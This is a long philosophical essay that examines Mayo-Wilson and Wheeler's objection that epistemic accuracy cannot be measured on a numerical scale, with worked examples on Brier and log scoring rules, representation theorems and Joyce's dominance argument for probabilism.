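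Independence requires that someone who prefers one prize to another also prefer a lottery containing the first to an otherwise identical lottery containing the second. If she prefers an orange to an apple, she should also prefer "an orange on heads, a banana on tails" to "an apple on heads, a banana on tails".

Independence lets a value found in one gamble carry over to others. Since she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of an orange, she can replace the apple in the coin toss with that chance. The coin toss then amounts to an 80% chance of an orange and a 20% chance of nothing. Any lottery over these prizes can be reduced in this way to some chance of an orange, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance, so that chance is the lottery's value.

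Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this in general. If someone's preferences meet the four conditions and some technical ones, her options can be assigned numbers so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. The numbers are unique up to a positive linear transformation, so they form an interval scale. We could just as well give "nothing" a value of 32 and an orange a value of 212, as long as an apple's value was 60% of the way between them. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected value meets all four conditions. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's case against the measurability claim therefore depends on whether comparisons of epistemic value can meet these conditions.

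### Whether the numbers describe anything

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem belongs to a family of representation theorems, which show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by numbers. Some of these theorems deliver credences as well as utilities, the numbers for how much a person values each outcome. Neth explains how Frank Ramsey did this in 1926. Suppose the fruit lover is indifferent between a certain apple and a ticket that brings her an orange if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, her credence in rain is

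(apple − nothing)/(orange − nothing) = (0.6 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.6.

Many philosophers have used representation theorems to say what credences and utilities are, and to argue that rational people have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject both uses. They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to endanger her, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem would assign him his old credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

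Excluding such cases requires a further premise linking the numbers to what people actually believe and want. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is unsupported as an empirical claim about people and uninteresting as a definition.

Much evidence counts against the empirical claim that people maximise expected utility. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. If "nothing" has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of one million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million, and the second implies the reverse.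 No assignment of utilities fits both choices, which together violate independence.

One could instead claim only that the numbers would describe people whose preferences met the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has evidence about such people, who might have reached the same preferences by some other rule. If credences and utilities are defined as whatever numbers the theorem supplies, people who violate its conditions don't have any. People who satisfy the conditions maximise expected utility automatically, so advising them to do so is pointless.

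Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that even ideal preferences can be described without probabilities. Suppose someone's choices fit a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. They fit equally well if her degrees of belief are the squares of these numbers, 0.49 and 0.09, and she weights each payoff by the square root of her degree of belief. These degrees of belief add up to 0.58, so they aren't probabilities. The representation theorem's uniqueness result doesn't exclude them, because it covers only representations that use probabilities and expected utility.

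As Meacham and Weisberg describe it, Zynda's response was to treat only the features common to all such representations as real. On this view, someone can in fact think rain more likely than not, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. A person deciding which of two claims to bet on may choose instantly when one is far more probable and hesitate when they are close, and a ranking alone can't explain the difference. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a later response to Zynda, proposes a test for whether two representations describe different states of mind or the same one in different notation.

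Meacham and Weisberg favour a modest approach, which keeps credences and utilities as theoretical notions derived from everyday ideas of confidence and desire and leaves psychologists to find out how they behave. This helps the measurability claim in one respect, since it suggests that a value can be numerical without a representation theorem to define it. But they support numerical degrees of belief by pointing to what differences in degree explain. Someone who defends accuracy in the same way would have to say what differences in accuracy explain, other than which credence is closer to the truth.

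Their objection is also weaker if preferences are used only for measurement. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring beliefs and desires from justifying decision theory's claims about them. A thermometer can measure a fever without constituting it, although a faulty one will mislead. Preferences might likewise reveal someone's credences without constituting them.

Neth develops a method of this sort that doesn't assume expected utility maximisation. Suppose someone can choose between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if a coin lands heads. If she chooses rain, she presumably thinks it more likely than heads. Many such comparisons can give a number for her credence. Suppose she considers 100 raffle tickets equally likely to win. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 69 of them, but would rather bet on any 71 than on rain, her credence in rain is about 0.7.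 She only has to prefer winning the prize to not winning it, so Neth's theorem covers people with Allais's preferences and people who find many outcomes incomparable. But the method measures only credences, not values, so it can't supply the numbers that a scoring rule needs.

### Measuring without lotteries

People can measure length without lotteries, by laying two rods end to end and checking whether together they match a third. If ten copies of a short rod match a long one, the long one is ten times as long. Ratios of lengths are therefore meaningful, as well as differences, so length has a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler note that the theorem for length doesn't require the continuity and independence conditions on lotteries. It still requires totality and transitivity, as does any theorem that assigns each object a single number, because any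 two numbers can be compared.

Temperatures don't add up in this way. Pouring together two cups of water at 20°C doesn't produce water at 40°C. Early thermometers used the expansion of a liquid, and their makers treated equal expansions as equal rises in temperature. But mercury and alcohol expand differently, so two thermometers that matched at a pair of fixed points could give different readings in between, much as plain distance and the Brier score give the same values at 0 and 1 but not between them. Physicists settled the question with thermodynamics, which defines temperature independently of any particular liquid. Similarly, the scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions later methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that put hardness on a ratio scale. A quantity that people can so far only rank may therefore turn out to be measurable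 once someone finds a suitable procedure or theory.

A natural scale of this kind still might not be the right one to average when making a choice. Dollars are a natural scale for money, but a person can reasonably prefer a certain $40 to a coin toss for $100, which pays $50 on average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would show that, for her, $40 is more than halfway in value from nothing to $100. The dollar amounts alone could not show this. Similarly, someone who found a natural unit for distance from the truth would still need a reason to minimise the average distance rather than, say, the average squared distance.

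## The argument that separation rules out measurement

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that people who accept the separation claim are not entitled to the measurability claim. Their argument has three premises.

- If epistemic value is numerical and its expected values mean something, comparisons of epistemic value must satisfy totality, transitivity, continuity and independence.
- In the theory of practical choice, facts about preferences justify these conditions. They include what people choose when they have to choose, and what they stand to lose if their preferences don't fit together.
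- If epistemic value does not depend on preferences, these facts can't justify the same conditions for epistemic value.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler then look for a purely epistemic justification of each condition and find none. This would show only that nobody has justified assigning numbers to accuracy. Accuracy could still be numerical, and someone might still find a justification that doesn't use preferences, as physicists did for temperature. But some of their examples are supposed to show that accuracy violates the conditions.

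Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler wrote the paper that makes this argument in 2014 but never published it in a journal. The version they archived in August 2019, which they list as a preprint, includes "the best of our failed attempts to appease journal referees". A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2023 lists the argument among the general objections to epistemic utility theory. The entry cites published answers to several other objections but none to this one, so most of the replies below draw on work that addresses other arguments.

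Some philosophers have argued directly that accuracy is a quantity. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew point out that truth values and credences are both numbers on the same scale, which makes them comparable. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler answer that one could also put the wavelengths of visible light and the frequencies of audible sound on a scale from 0 to 1, but that wouldn't make red closer to middle C than to blue. A defender can reply that a credence is an estimate of a truth value, whereas nobody uses a colour to estimate a pitch. This reply gives "closer" a meaning, but it doesn't settle whether an error of 0.4 is twice as bad as an error of 0.2, as it is if we measure plain distance, or four times as bad, as it is if we use the Brier score.

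### Totality: chemistry and Taft's moustache

Suppose Alison doubts that most chemical elements are metals but is confident that President Taft wore a handlebar moustache. Bill is confident of the first claim and doubts the second. Both claims are true. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think it reasonable to say that Bill is more accurate about chemistry and Alison about Taft, without saying who is more accurate overall. They compare this to asking how far Berlin is from Paris and London. Most people would give two distances. A travelling salesperson might have a reason to add them up, but that reason would come from her interests.

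Forcing people to choose can make their preferences total, but it can't settle which of two people is more accurate. The set of beliefs that Alison would choose to have need not be closer to the truth.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the obvious solution, scoring each belief and adding up the scores with all propositions treated equally, still assigns weights to the propositions. Equal weights imply that a gain in accuracy about moustaches makes up for an equal loss about chemistry, which is a judgment about importance and not about closeness to the truth. They also call the idea of equal treatment ambiguous. Suppose Alison's credences are 0.3 for the claim about metals and 0.9 for the claim about Taft's moustache, and Bill's are 0.9 and 0.2. Their total Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.50 and 0.65, so Alison does better. If we also score their credences in the negation of the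 metals claim, which are 0.7 and 0.1, the totals become 0.99 and 0.66, and Bill does better even though neither has changed their mind. Scoring the negation of the claim about Taft as well would put Alison ahead again, but a defender of equal treatment would need a rule for which propositions to include.

Adding further epistemic goods to the list doesn't obviously help. Giving accuracy more weight for propositions that explain more, for example, requires comparing how much they explain, and it is unclear whether particle physics explains more or less than the theory of spacetime. A proposition can also explain more than another but have less evidence in its favour. Combining several such rankings into one runs into impossibility results like those Kenneth Arrow proved about voting, unless the rankings already contain numerical information, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

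Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also use a test for incomparability from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Someone may be reluctant to call either a Rembrandt or a performance of Gershwin more valuable. If the two were equally valuable, a performance with slightly better-tuned kettledrums would be more valuable than the Rembrandt. Most people who were reluctant to rank the original pair are still reluctant to rank this one, which suggests that the original two are incomparable rather than equal. The epistemic version uses two truths, one from mechanics and one from genetics. Alison's credences in them are 0.4 and 0.6, Bill's are 0.6 and 0.4, and Carole's are 0.4 and 0.61. Carole is more accurate than Alison, but it isn't clear that she is more accurate than Bill.

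On an equally weighted Brier score, Carole does beat Bill, by 0.512 to 0.52. A defender could say that we hesitate only because the difference is so small. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still can't tell after a sock goes into one of them, even though both suitcases have definite weights. But scales would show which suitcase is heavier. With Bill and Carole, we already know all the credences and both truth values, so the defender has to explain what further fact we are missing.

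A last argument for incomparability seems weaker. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler adapt Elizabeth Anderson's theory of value to suggest that we value things differently when we do different things to promote them. A physicist proves lemmas to become more accurate about a mathematical conjecture, and calibrates instruments to become more accurate about particles. But people also earn money in very different ways, and the sums they earn are still comparable.

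The strongest reply is that epistemic utility theory may not need to rank Alison against Bill, because its main results concern what one person should believe about a given set of propositions. If Alison has probabilistic credences and scores each of them by a strictly proper rule, she expects to do best by keeping them, whatever fixed positive weights she gives to chemistry and to Taft. Changing any credence would increase the expected penalty for that credence.

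Economists have also proved versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that drop totality and give each option a range of numbers instead of one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that these theorems need technical assumptions that defenders of separation can't justify. Some assume that a countable set of options comes arbitrarily close to all the others. This is true of credences between 0 and 1, since fractions come arbitrarily close to every number in that range, but only if credences are numbers. The theorems also don't single out one measure up to a positive linear transformation, so they leave open whose measure, if anyone's, is correct.

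### Transitivity: a cycle of three people

For the next condition, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider three true propositions and count one person as more accurate than another if she is closer to the truth about most of them.

| | Credence in p | Credence in q | Credence in r | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Bill | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Carole | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.02 |

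Bill beats Alison on p and q, Carole beats Bill on q and r, and Alison beats Carole on p and r. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle when three voters rank three candidates.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concede that the counting may be at fault. Adding up scores removes the cycle, as the last column shows, and the log score and plain distance put the three people in the same order as the Brier score. But they argue that escaping the cycle requires a rule for trading accuracy about one proposition against accuracy about another, and that, by their earlier argument, the separation claim gives no grounds for choosing one.

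So the cycle adds little to the case against totality. One could also say that transitivity is part of what "closer to the truth" means, just as it is part of what "taller than" means, and needs no money-pump argument to support it. The cycle would then show that counting propositions doesn't measure closeness. Unlike height, though, accuracy about several propositions has more than one dimension, so this reply assumes that there is such a thing as being closer overall.

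### Independence: averages and lotteries

To apply the other two conditions, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler need something in epistemology that corresponds to a lottery, and they first try an intermediate belief state. For example, a credence of 0.5 in rain is halfway between credences of 0.4 and 0.6, and it can be scored like any other credence. Suppose Alison is more accurate than Bill. Independence would then require that moving Carole's credences part of the way towards Alison's gives a more accurate result than moving them the same fraction of the way towards Bill's.

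The Brier score violates this requirement. In their example, p and q are both true, and Carole's credences move 1/25 of the way.

| | Credence in p | Credence in q | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Bill | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8125 |
| Carole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carole, moved towards Alison | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9802 |
| Carole, moved towards Bill | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.9613 |

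Alison is more accurate than Bill, but Carole does better by moving towards Bill because she is already right about p and completely wrong about q. On the Brier score, a small change in credence matters much more far from the truth than near it. Moving towards Bill raises her credence in q by 0.02, compared with 0.01 if she moves towards Alison, and the extra loss on p is tiny.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that similar cases exist for every strictly proper rule. This is correct if the same rule applies to each proposition and we can choose which propositions are true. Under such a rule, a small increase in credence worsens the score if the proposition is false and improves it if the proposition is true, and the ratio of these two rates depends on the credence. The two rates therefore can't both be constant, as independence would require here.

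But a lottery between two outcomes is different from their average. A ticket that pays either an apple or an orange does not pay half of each. Suppose instead that Carole has a 1/25 chance of acquiring Alison's credences and otherwise keeps her own. Her expected Brier score is then 0.625/25 + 24/25 = 0.985. With the same chance of acquiring Bill's credences, it is 0.9925. The lottery involving Alison is better, as independence requires. Any ranking of lotteries by expected score satisfies independence, whatever the scores are.

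Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler anticipate the reply, and note that a lottery with fruit prizes needn't itself be a fruit. They imagine an experimenter who picks a red or a green apple to show someone and controls the person's belief about its colour by adjusting the lights. That person could say which lotteries over apples and beliefs she prefers, but the separation claim makes her preferences irrelevant. They conclude that scoring each lottery by its average inaccuracy begs the question, because it assumes that inaccuracy is already a number one can average.

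However, their example is a poor one. They compare someone whose credence that the apple is red is always 0.6 with someone who is equally likely to see a red apple and be certain that it is red, or to see a green apple and be certain that it isn't. The second person is right either way, so she is more accurate than the first in both cases, and we don't need to average over them.

A harder case would be a choice between a credence of 0.5 in a truth and a coin toss between credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in it. The coin toss has the lower expected inaccuracy by plain distance (0.45 against 0.5) but the higher by the Brier score (0.325 against 0.25). The two measures rank single credences identically, so that ranking doesn't determine which average to use. The charge of begging the question seems justified here.

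One might avoid this argument by denying that expected epistemic value has to be a kind of epistemic value. Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, calls this an extreme move. If a procedure accepts a true hypothesis with probability p, and accepting and not accepting it have epistemic utilities U₁ and U₂, he takes the value of the procedure to be pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂. He holds that anything that doesn't behave this way is not a utility. This makes the defender's task harder, because calling accuracy a utility doesn't show that it behaves this way.

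Strict propriety requires only a fairly ordinary lottery. When a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain considers having a credence of 0.8, she can regard it as a 0.7 chance of having that credence on a wet day and a 0.3 chance of having it on a dry one, without imagining anyone tampering with the lights. But she still needs a reason to rank the options by their average penalties. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call the missing premise the Bridge Principle, which is that a person ought to value one belief state above another if and only if its expected epistemic value is greater. They derive it from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They acknowledge that Pettigrew has defended it in another way, but they doubt that his additivity assumptions have a purely epistemic justification.

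### Continuity and numerical belief

In epistemology, continuity means that no belief state is infinitely more accurate than another. This seems easy to accept, because even the worst possible state, presumably complete confidence in every falsehood, would not be infinitely bad.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that this assumes confidence has a maximum. Accuracy arguments for probabilism often begin by allowing credences of any size and then try to prove that rational ones lie between 0 and 1. Joyce's later paper contains a reply. Someone with a credence of 1.4 in rain would be closer to the truth with 1.2, whether or not it rains. Joyce needs only the ranking of the two credences to rule out 1.4, so he can establish the limits before assuming continuity.

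The log score is more problematic because it gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood. A lottery with any positive chance of that outcome has an infinite expected penalty, which violates continuity. Someone who uses the log score must therefore give up continuity or exclude credences of exactly 0 and 1. The Brier score avoids the problem as long as the number of propositions is finite. If someone had a credence of 0.5 in each of infinitely many propositions, equal weights would make her total penalty infinite, so keeping it finite would require unequal weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Sean Walsh, Mikayla Kelley and Michael Nielsen that extends dominance results to infinite sets of propositions, so the problem does not necessarily defeat the accuracy argument.

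A more general objection is that averaging two belief states to get an intermediate one requires numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that assuming probabilistic credences at the start would be circular, because the accuracy argument is supposed to explain why beliefs should behave like probabilities. They also say that without betting odds or fair prices, there is little reason to assume numerical credences at all.

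A defender might start instead from comparative beliefs, such as the belief that rain is more likely than snow. The philosopher Jason Konek notes that many Bayesians, including Joyce, use such comparisons to explain what credences are, usually with the help of a representation theorem. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that the least controversial conditions on comparisons don't determine unique numbers. Suppose one person thinks a proposition is less likely than its negation, a second thinks the two are equally likely, and a third thinks the proposition is more likely. We could represent the first person by a credence of 1/3, the second by 1/2, and the third by either 0.6 or 0.75. The midpoint between the first and third credences is then either about 0.47 or about 0.54. If the proposition is true, the second person's credence is more accurate than the midpoint if we choose 0.6 for the third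 person, but less accurate if we choose 0.75.

Stronger conditions would determine the numbers, but the ones they know of also guarantee that the numbers are probabilities, which is what the accuracy argument for probabilism is meant to prove.

This dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Numerical credences need not be probabilistic. Someone could have a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and the accuracy argument shows what is wrong with that. Assuming that people have numerical credences may therefore be a bold idealisation, but it isn't circular. Separation is also compatible with measuring credences through choices. Even if the value of a belief does not depend on preferences, a bet can still be evidence of how confident the bettor is.

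### What dominance arguments need

Joyce's argument for probabilism uses dominance instead of expected values, so it needs neither lotteries nor the conditions on them. It compares belief states only under the same state of the world. It doesn't need totality either, so Bill and Alison can remain incomparable. To rule out credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, it is enough that credences of 0.5 in each are better whether or not it rains.

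It is hard to dispute that one belief state is more accurate overall than another if it is closer to the truth about at least one proposition and no further from it about any other. Joyce shows that such comparisons, together with dominance, are enough to derive the laws that credences must be 1 in logical truths, 0 in contradictions, and between 0 and 1 in everything else. They are not enough to derive the law that the credences in rain and no rain must add up to 1.

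For that, the argument needs a trade-off, because moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 always makes one of the two credences less accurate. Someone has to judge that the other credence's gain in accuracy outweighs this loss, as it does on the Brier score but not on plain distance. This judgment is much more modest than weighing accuracy about chemistry against accuracy about Taft, because the two propositions concern the same question, but it still doesn't follow from a ranking of individual credences.

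Joyce considers requiring estimates to be additive, meaning that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. Jeffrey thought this requirement as obvious as the laws of logic. Joyce doubts that it would persuade a sceptic, since requiring additive estimates of truth values amounts to requiring additive credences.

### Vagueness and the choice of a measure

Joyce hoped to avoid choosing a single measure by relying only on claims that hold under every reasonable way of making "accurate" precise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that a precise version of accuracy could use any ordered set of grades, numerical or not. They add that agreement between numerical versions would not show that there is a common quantity. Two people may both prefer oranges to apples, one for the taste and the other for her health, even though there is no such quantity as distance from the best fruit.

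The point about fruit doesn't seem to undermine Joyce's argument. If every reasonable measure shows that a person's credences are defective, it doesn't matter whether the measures have a quantity in common. The point about non-numerical grades is better, because the theorem about strictly proper rules doesn't cover such grades.

Even among numerical measures, there is a difficulty that Aaron Bronfman raised in unpublished work. Each measure may show that a person's credences are dominated, but by different alternatives. In Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, the example is Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. One measure is the log score. The other is the spherical score, a strictly proper rule with a penalty of

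1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²)

for a credence x in a truth, and the same formula with x and 1 − x exchanged for a falsehood. On the log score, the probabilistic alternatives that dominate Phil's credences have a credence in the proposition between about 0.849 and 0.859. On the spherical score, the range is about 0.839 to 0.848. The two ranges don't overlap, and Pettigrew reports that no other alternative dominates Phil's credences on both scores either.

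Pettigrew considers three views about what makes a measure legitimate, and argues that the accuracy argument has trouble with each.

If one measure is correct but we can't know which, there are four possibilities, because the proposition may be true or false and the correct measure may be the log score or the spherical score. No alternative credences are better than Phil's in all four, so Phil's credences are not dominated.

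If accuracy is vague, as Joyce suggests, then for Pettigrew one set of credences counts as more accurate than another only if it is more accurate on every legitimate measure. No alternative beats Phil's credences in every state of the world on all of these measures, so again nothing dominates them. A defender of Joyce could dispute how Pettigrew applies the idea of vagueness. On every way of making "bald" precise, some number of hairs marks the boundary, although no single number marks it on all of them. Likewise, on every measure *some* alternative dominates Phil's credences. Joyce needs this to show that they are defective, and he denies that the argument also has to tell Phil which credences to adopt. But a person might reasonably doubt that her credences are irrational if nobody can name an alternative that is definitely better.

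Finally, each person might choose her own measure. The accuracy argument would then work, because Phil would have only one measure to consider. But Pettigrew thinks this asks too much of people, because if several measures are permissible, a person should also be allowed to value accuracy without choosing between them. He therefore adds a symmetry condition that leaves only the Brier score.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler attribute to Pettigrew the view that each person chooses her own measure, quoting a sentence from his 2016 book. His later reply makes it hard to read that sentence as his settled position. Their objection still matters, since others may hold the view. They say that once accuracy depends on a person's subjective interests, epistemic utility theory becomes ordinary decision theory, and the contrast between subjective inaccuracy and subjective preference is "a distinction without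 a difference".

That goes too far. Someone who chooses between the Brier score and the log score gives up the separation of measure, but she can still value accuracy for its own sake. She still isn't free to count money or comfort as accuracy. Philosophers have not always been clear about whose value they are measuring. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, an earlier version of the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, defined epistemic utility as the purely epistemic value an agent would attach to a belief state. The current entry refers only to the value of the state.

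### Whether preferences do better

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that epistemic utility theory is either speculative metaphysics without foundations or a part of ordinary decision theory with sound practical foundations. They recommend the practical version, in which everyday decisions and scientific inference lie on a continuum and preferences influence both, though to very different degrees.

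But by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's own account, preferences don't justify all four conditions either. Forced choices establish totality only if choosing something is the same as preferring it, and they call this crude behaviourism implausible. They also reject continuity as a general requirement. If these gaps don't prevent economists from using utilities, it is not obvious why similar gaps should prevent epistemologists from using scores.

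The fruit lotteries do give practical theory a procedure that yields numbers with a clear meaning. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's best point is that how we measure something determines which conditions we may assume it satisfies, and defenders of separation have not said how anyone would measure accuracy.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider borrowing the method used for length, but it requires an operation like laying rods end to end, and they can't see what it would be to join a belief in p to a belief in q. Other methods need neither such an operation nor lotteries. One, which psychologists call conjoint measurement, derives the numbers from trade-offs. Suppose p and q are both true, and that raising a credence in p from 0.1 to 0.2 would exactly make up for a certain loss of accuracy about q. If raising it from 0.2 to 0.31 would make up for the same loss, the two rises are equal improvements.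 With enough consistent trade-offs, one can construct an interval scale. But someone still has to judge when a gain in accuracy about p makes up for a loss about q, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think closeness to the truth doesn't determine this.

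## Deriving a measure from closeness to the truth

Since 1998, philosophers have proposed several lists of conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet, hoping that closeness to the truth will single out one measure or one family of measures. Each list has to exclude plain distance. In Levinstein's example of the three-ball urn, plain distance favours credences of 0 in every colour over credences of 1/3 in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses the same credences to show that the accuracy argument for probabilism fails unless something rules out plain distance.

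Suppose someone lowers all three credences from 1/3 by 0.01. Her credence in the colour drawn becomes less accurate by 0.01, but the other two each become more accurate by 0.01. Her total penalty falls by 0.01, and she can repeat the move until all three credences reach 0. Under the Brier score, if her credence in each colour is x, a small reduction raises her penalty by 2(1 − x) per unit for the colour drawn and lowers it by 2x per unit for each of the other two. The increase equals the total decrease when x is 1/3, so she no longer benefits from lowering her credences from there.

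### How much depends on the exponent

Squaring the errors works in this example, but other powers do not. Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, replaces the 2 in the Brier score with an exponent n. Someone with a credence of x in each colour then has a total penalty of (1 − x)ⁿ + 2xⁿ. If n is above 1, the penalty is lowest when

x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/(n − 1))).

| Exponent | Best equal credence in each colour | Sum of the three |
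|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 1.99 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

With an exponent of 2.01, credences of about 0.335 in each colour score better than credences of 1/3, whichever ball someone draws. The proof that no alternative dominates probabilistic credences therefore fails, as it does with an exponent of 1.99. This problem arises only when there are at least three possible outcomes. For rain and no rain, every exponent above 1 makes 0.5 the best equal credence, so readers can't see from the simplest illustrations of the accuracy argument how much it depends on squaring.

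With an exponent very close to 2, the credences that score best in expectation are still very close to the probabilities, so a tiny error in the exponent would matter little. But it is hard to see why a measure of closeness to the truth should use 2 rather than 3.

Other strictly proper rules, such as the log score, also work, but Norton argues that strictly proper rules are rare among the measures that might seem reasonable. Once someone has chosen a smooth penalty for credences in falsehoods, strict propriety determines the penalty for credences in truths, apart from an added constant. Suppose the penalty is x³ for a credence of x in a falsehood and zero for certainty of a truth. The penalty for a credence of x in a truth must then be 1/2 − 3x²/2 + x³. The more obvious choice, (1 − x)³, would not give a strictly proper rule.

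Norton concludes that the argument for probabilism is circular, because its defenders choose the measure that gives them the result they want. He expects every such proof to fail in this way, since its premises must be at least as strong as its conclusion. But that is true of every valid deductive argument, and some are informative. The charge of circularity should depend on whether someone who has not yet accepted probabilism would have a reason to accept the conditions on the measure.

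### Midpoints and distances

One of Joyce's conditions in 1998 was that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. For example, if it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a Brier score of 0.52, and so do credences of 0.4 in each. The midpoint, 0.5 in each, has a score of 0.50.

Joyce defended the condition by saying that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 does not improve accuracy, then moving the same distance again, to 0.4 and 0.4, should not improve it either. The philosopher Patrick Maher replied that this supports only a weaker condition, that the midpoint is no worse than the two ends. Plain distance meets the weaker condition and satisfies Joyce's defence, since it gives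 all three pairs a total penalty of 1, so neither step improves accuracy. Maher also proved that if the weaker condition replaces Joyce's, some measures meet every condition on the list but still don't support the argument for probabilism.

Joyce also had a symmetry condition. If two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, a set a quarter of the way from one to the other must be exactly as inaccurate as a set three quarters of the way, and likewise for other fractions. According to Norton, the Brier score is the only rule in his family of rules with exponents above 1 that satisfies this condition, and Joyce's rationale for the condition mostly restates the formula in words.

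In 2010, Leitgeb and Pettigrew required inaccuracy to increase with the straight-line distance between a person's credences and the truth values. With their other conditions, this leaves only the Brier score. But they gave no reason to measure in a straight line, as Pettigrew later objected. The distance could instead be the sum of the individual errors, just as a taxi's trip on a grid of streets is the sum of the distances in each direction. The other conditions then leave only this distance itself as the measure of inaccuracy. In the urn example, credences of 0, 0 and 0 are 1 unit from the truth on either method. Credences of 1/3 in each colour are about 0.82 units away in a straight line, but 1.33 units away when the errors are added. The choice of distance, which they did not justify, therefore determines which set is more accurate.

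Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia, also in 2010, tried to justify the Brier score by considering how people rank propositions. Suppose one person has credences of 0.3 and 0.6 in two propositions, a second has 0.6 and 0.9, and a third has 0.9 and 0.6. The absolute differences from the first person's credences add up to 0.6 for both the second person and the third. But the first two people think the second proposition is more likely, while the third thinks the first is. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia find it natural to say that the third person is further from the first. Summing the squared differences gives this result, with 0.36 for the third person and 0.18 for the second.

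Their argument also assumes that inaccuracy depends on the difference between a credence and the truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia challenges this assumption by suggesting the ratio as an alternative. With ratios, the argument's conditions permit a measure that adds up −ln x for each credence x in a truth but, unlike the log score, ignores credences in falsehoods. Someone certain of every proposition, true or false, would get a perfect score, so this measure can't support probabilism.

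Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, object that other intuitions count against the Brier score. Suppose three propositions are true. One forecaster gives them credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard find the second forecaster more accurate, but the first has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.77 against 0.81. They suggest that people who share D'Agostino and Sinigaglia's intuition may simply dislike large errors more than they value getting some things exactly right. If so, the intuition reflects an attitude to risk rather than the nature of accuracy.

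### Starting from credences that are clearly rational

In 2009, Joyce instead required that no alternative dominate any probabilistic set of credences, and he defended this by appealing to chances. Someone who knows that the urn holds one ball of each colour, and nothing else relevant, should have a credence of 1/3 in each. If a measure made other credences more accurate whichever ball came out, it would permit her to abandon the only rational response to her evidence. Joyce thought that any probabilistic credences could match the known chances in some situation, so the same argument applies to all of them.

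Alan Hájek objected that some propositions may not have chances, including propositions about the chances themselves and perhaps those about mathematics, ethics or what time it is now. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker 2017) adds further cases. A past event, such as Lincoln's assassination, now has a chance of 0 or 1, so nobody can learn that its chance is 0.7. There may be some chance that nobody has any beliefs right now, but it would never be rational to be certain that nobody does. Someone might also be certain that a proposition has a chance of 1 but have a credence of 0 in it. Her credences could obey the laws of probability, but no knowledge of the chances would make them rational.

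These examples refute the claim that any probabilistic credences could be the rational response to known chances, but Joyce may not need that claim. If a measure depends only on credences and truth values, it scores credences of 0.7 and 0.3 about Lincoln in the same way as the same credences about a biased coin. Because those credences could be rational for the coin, no other credences may dominate them on that measure, even when they are about Lincoln. This reply also assumes that one measure applies to every subject matter.

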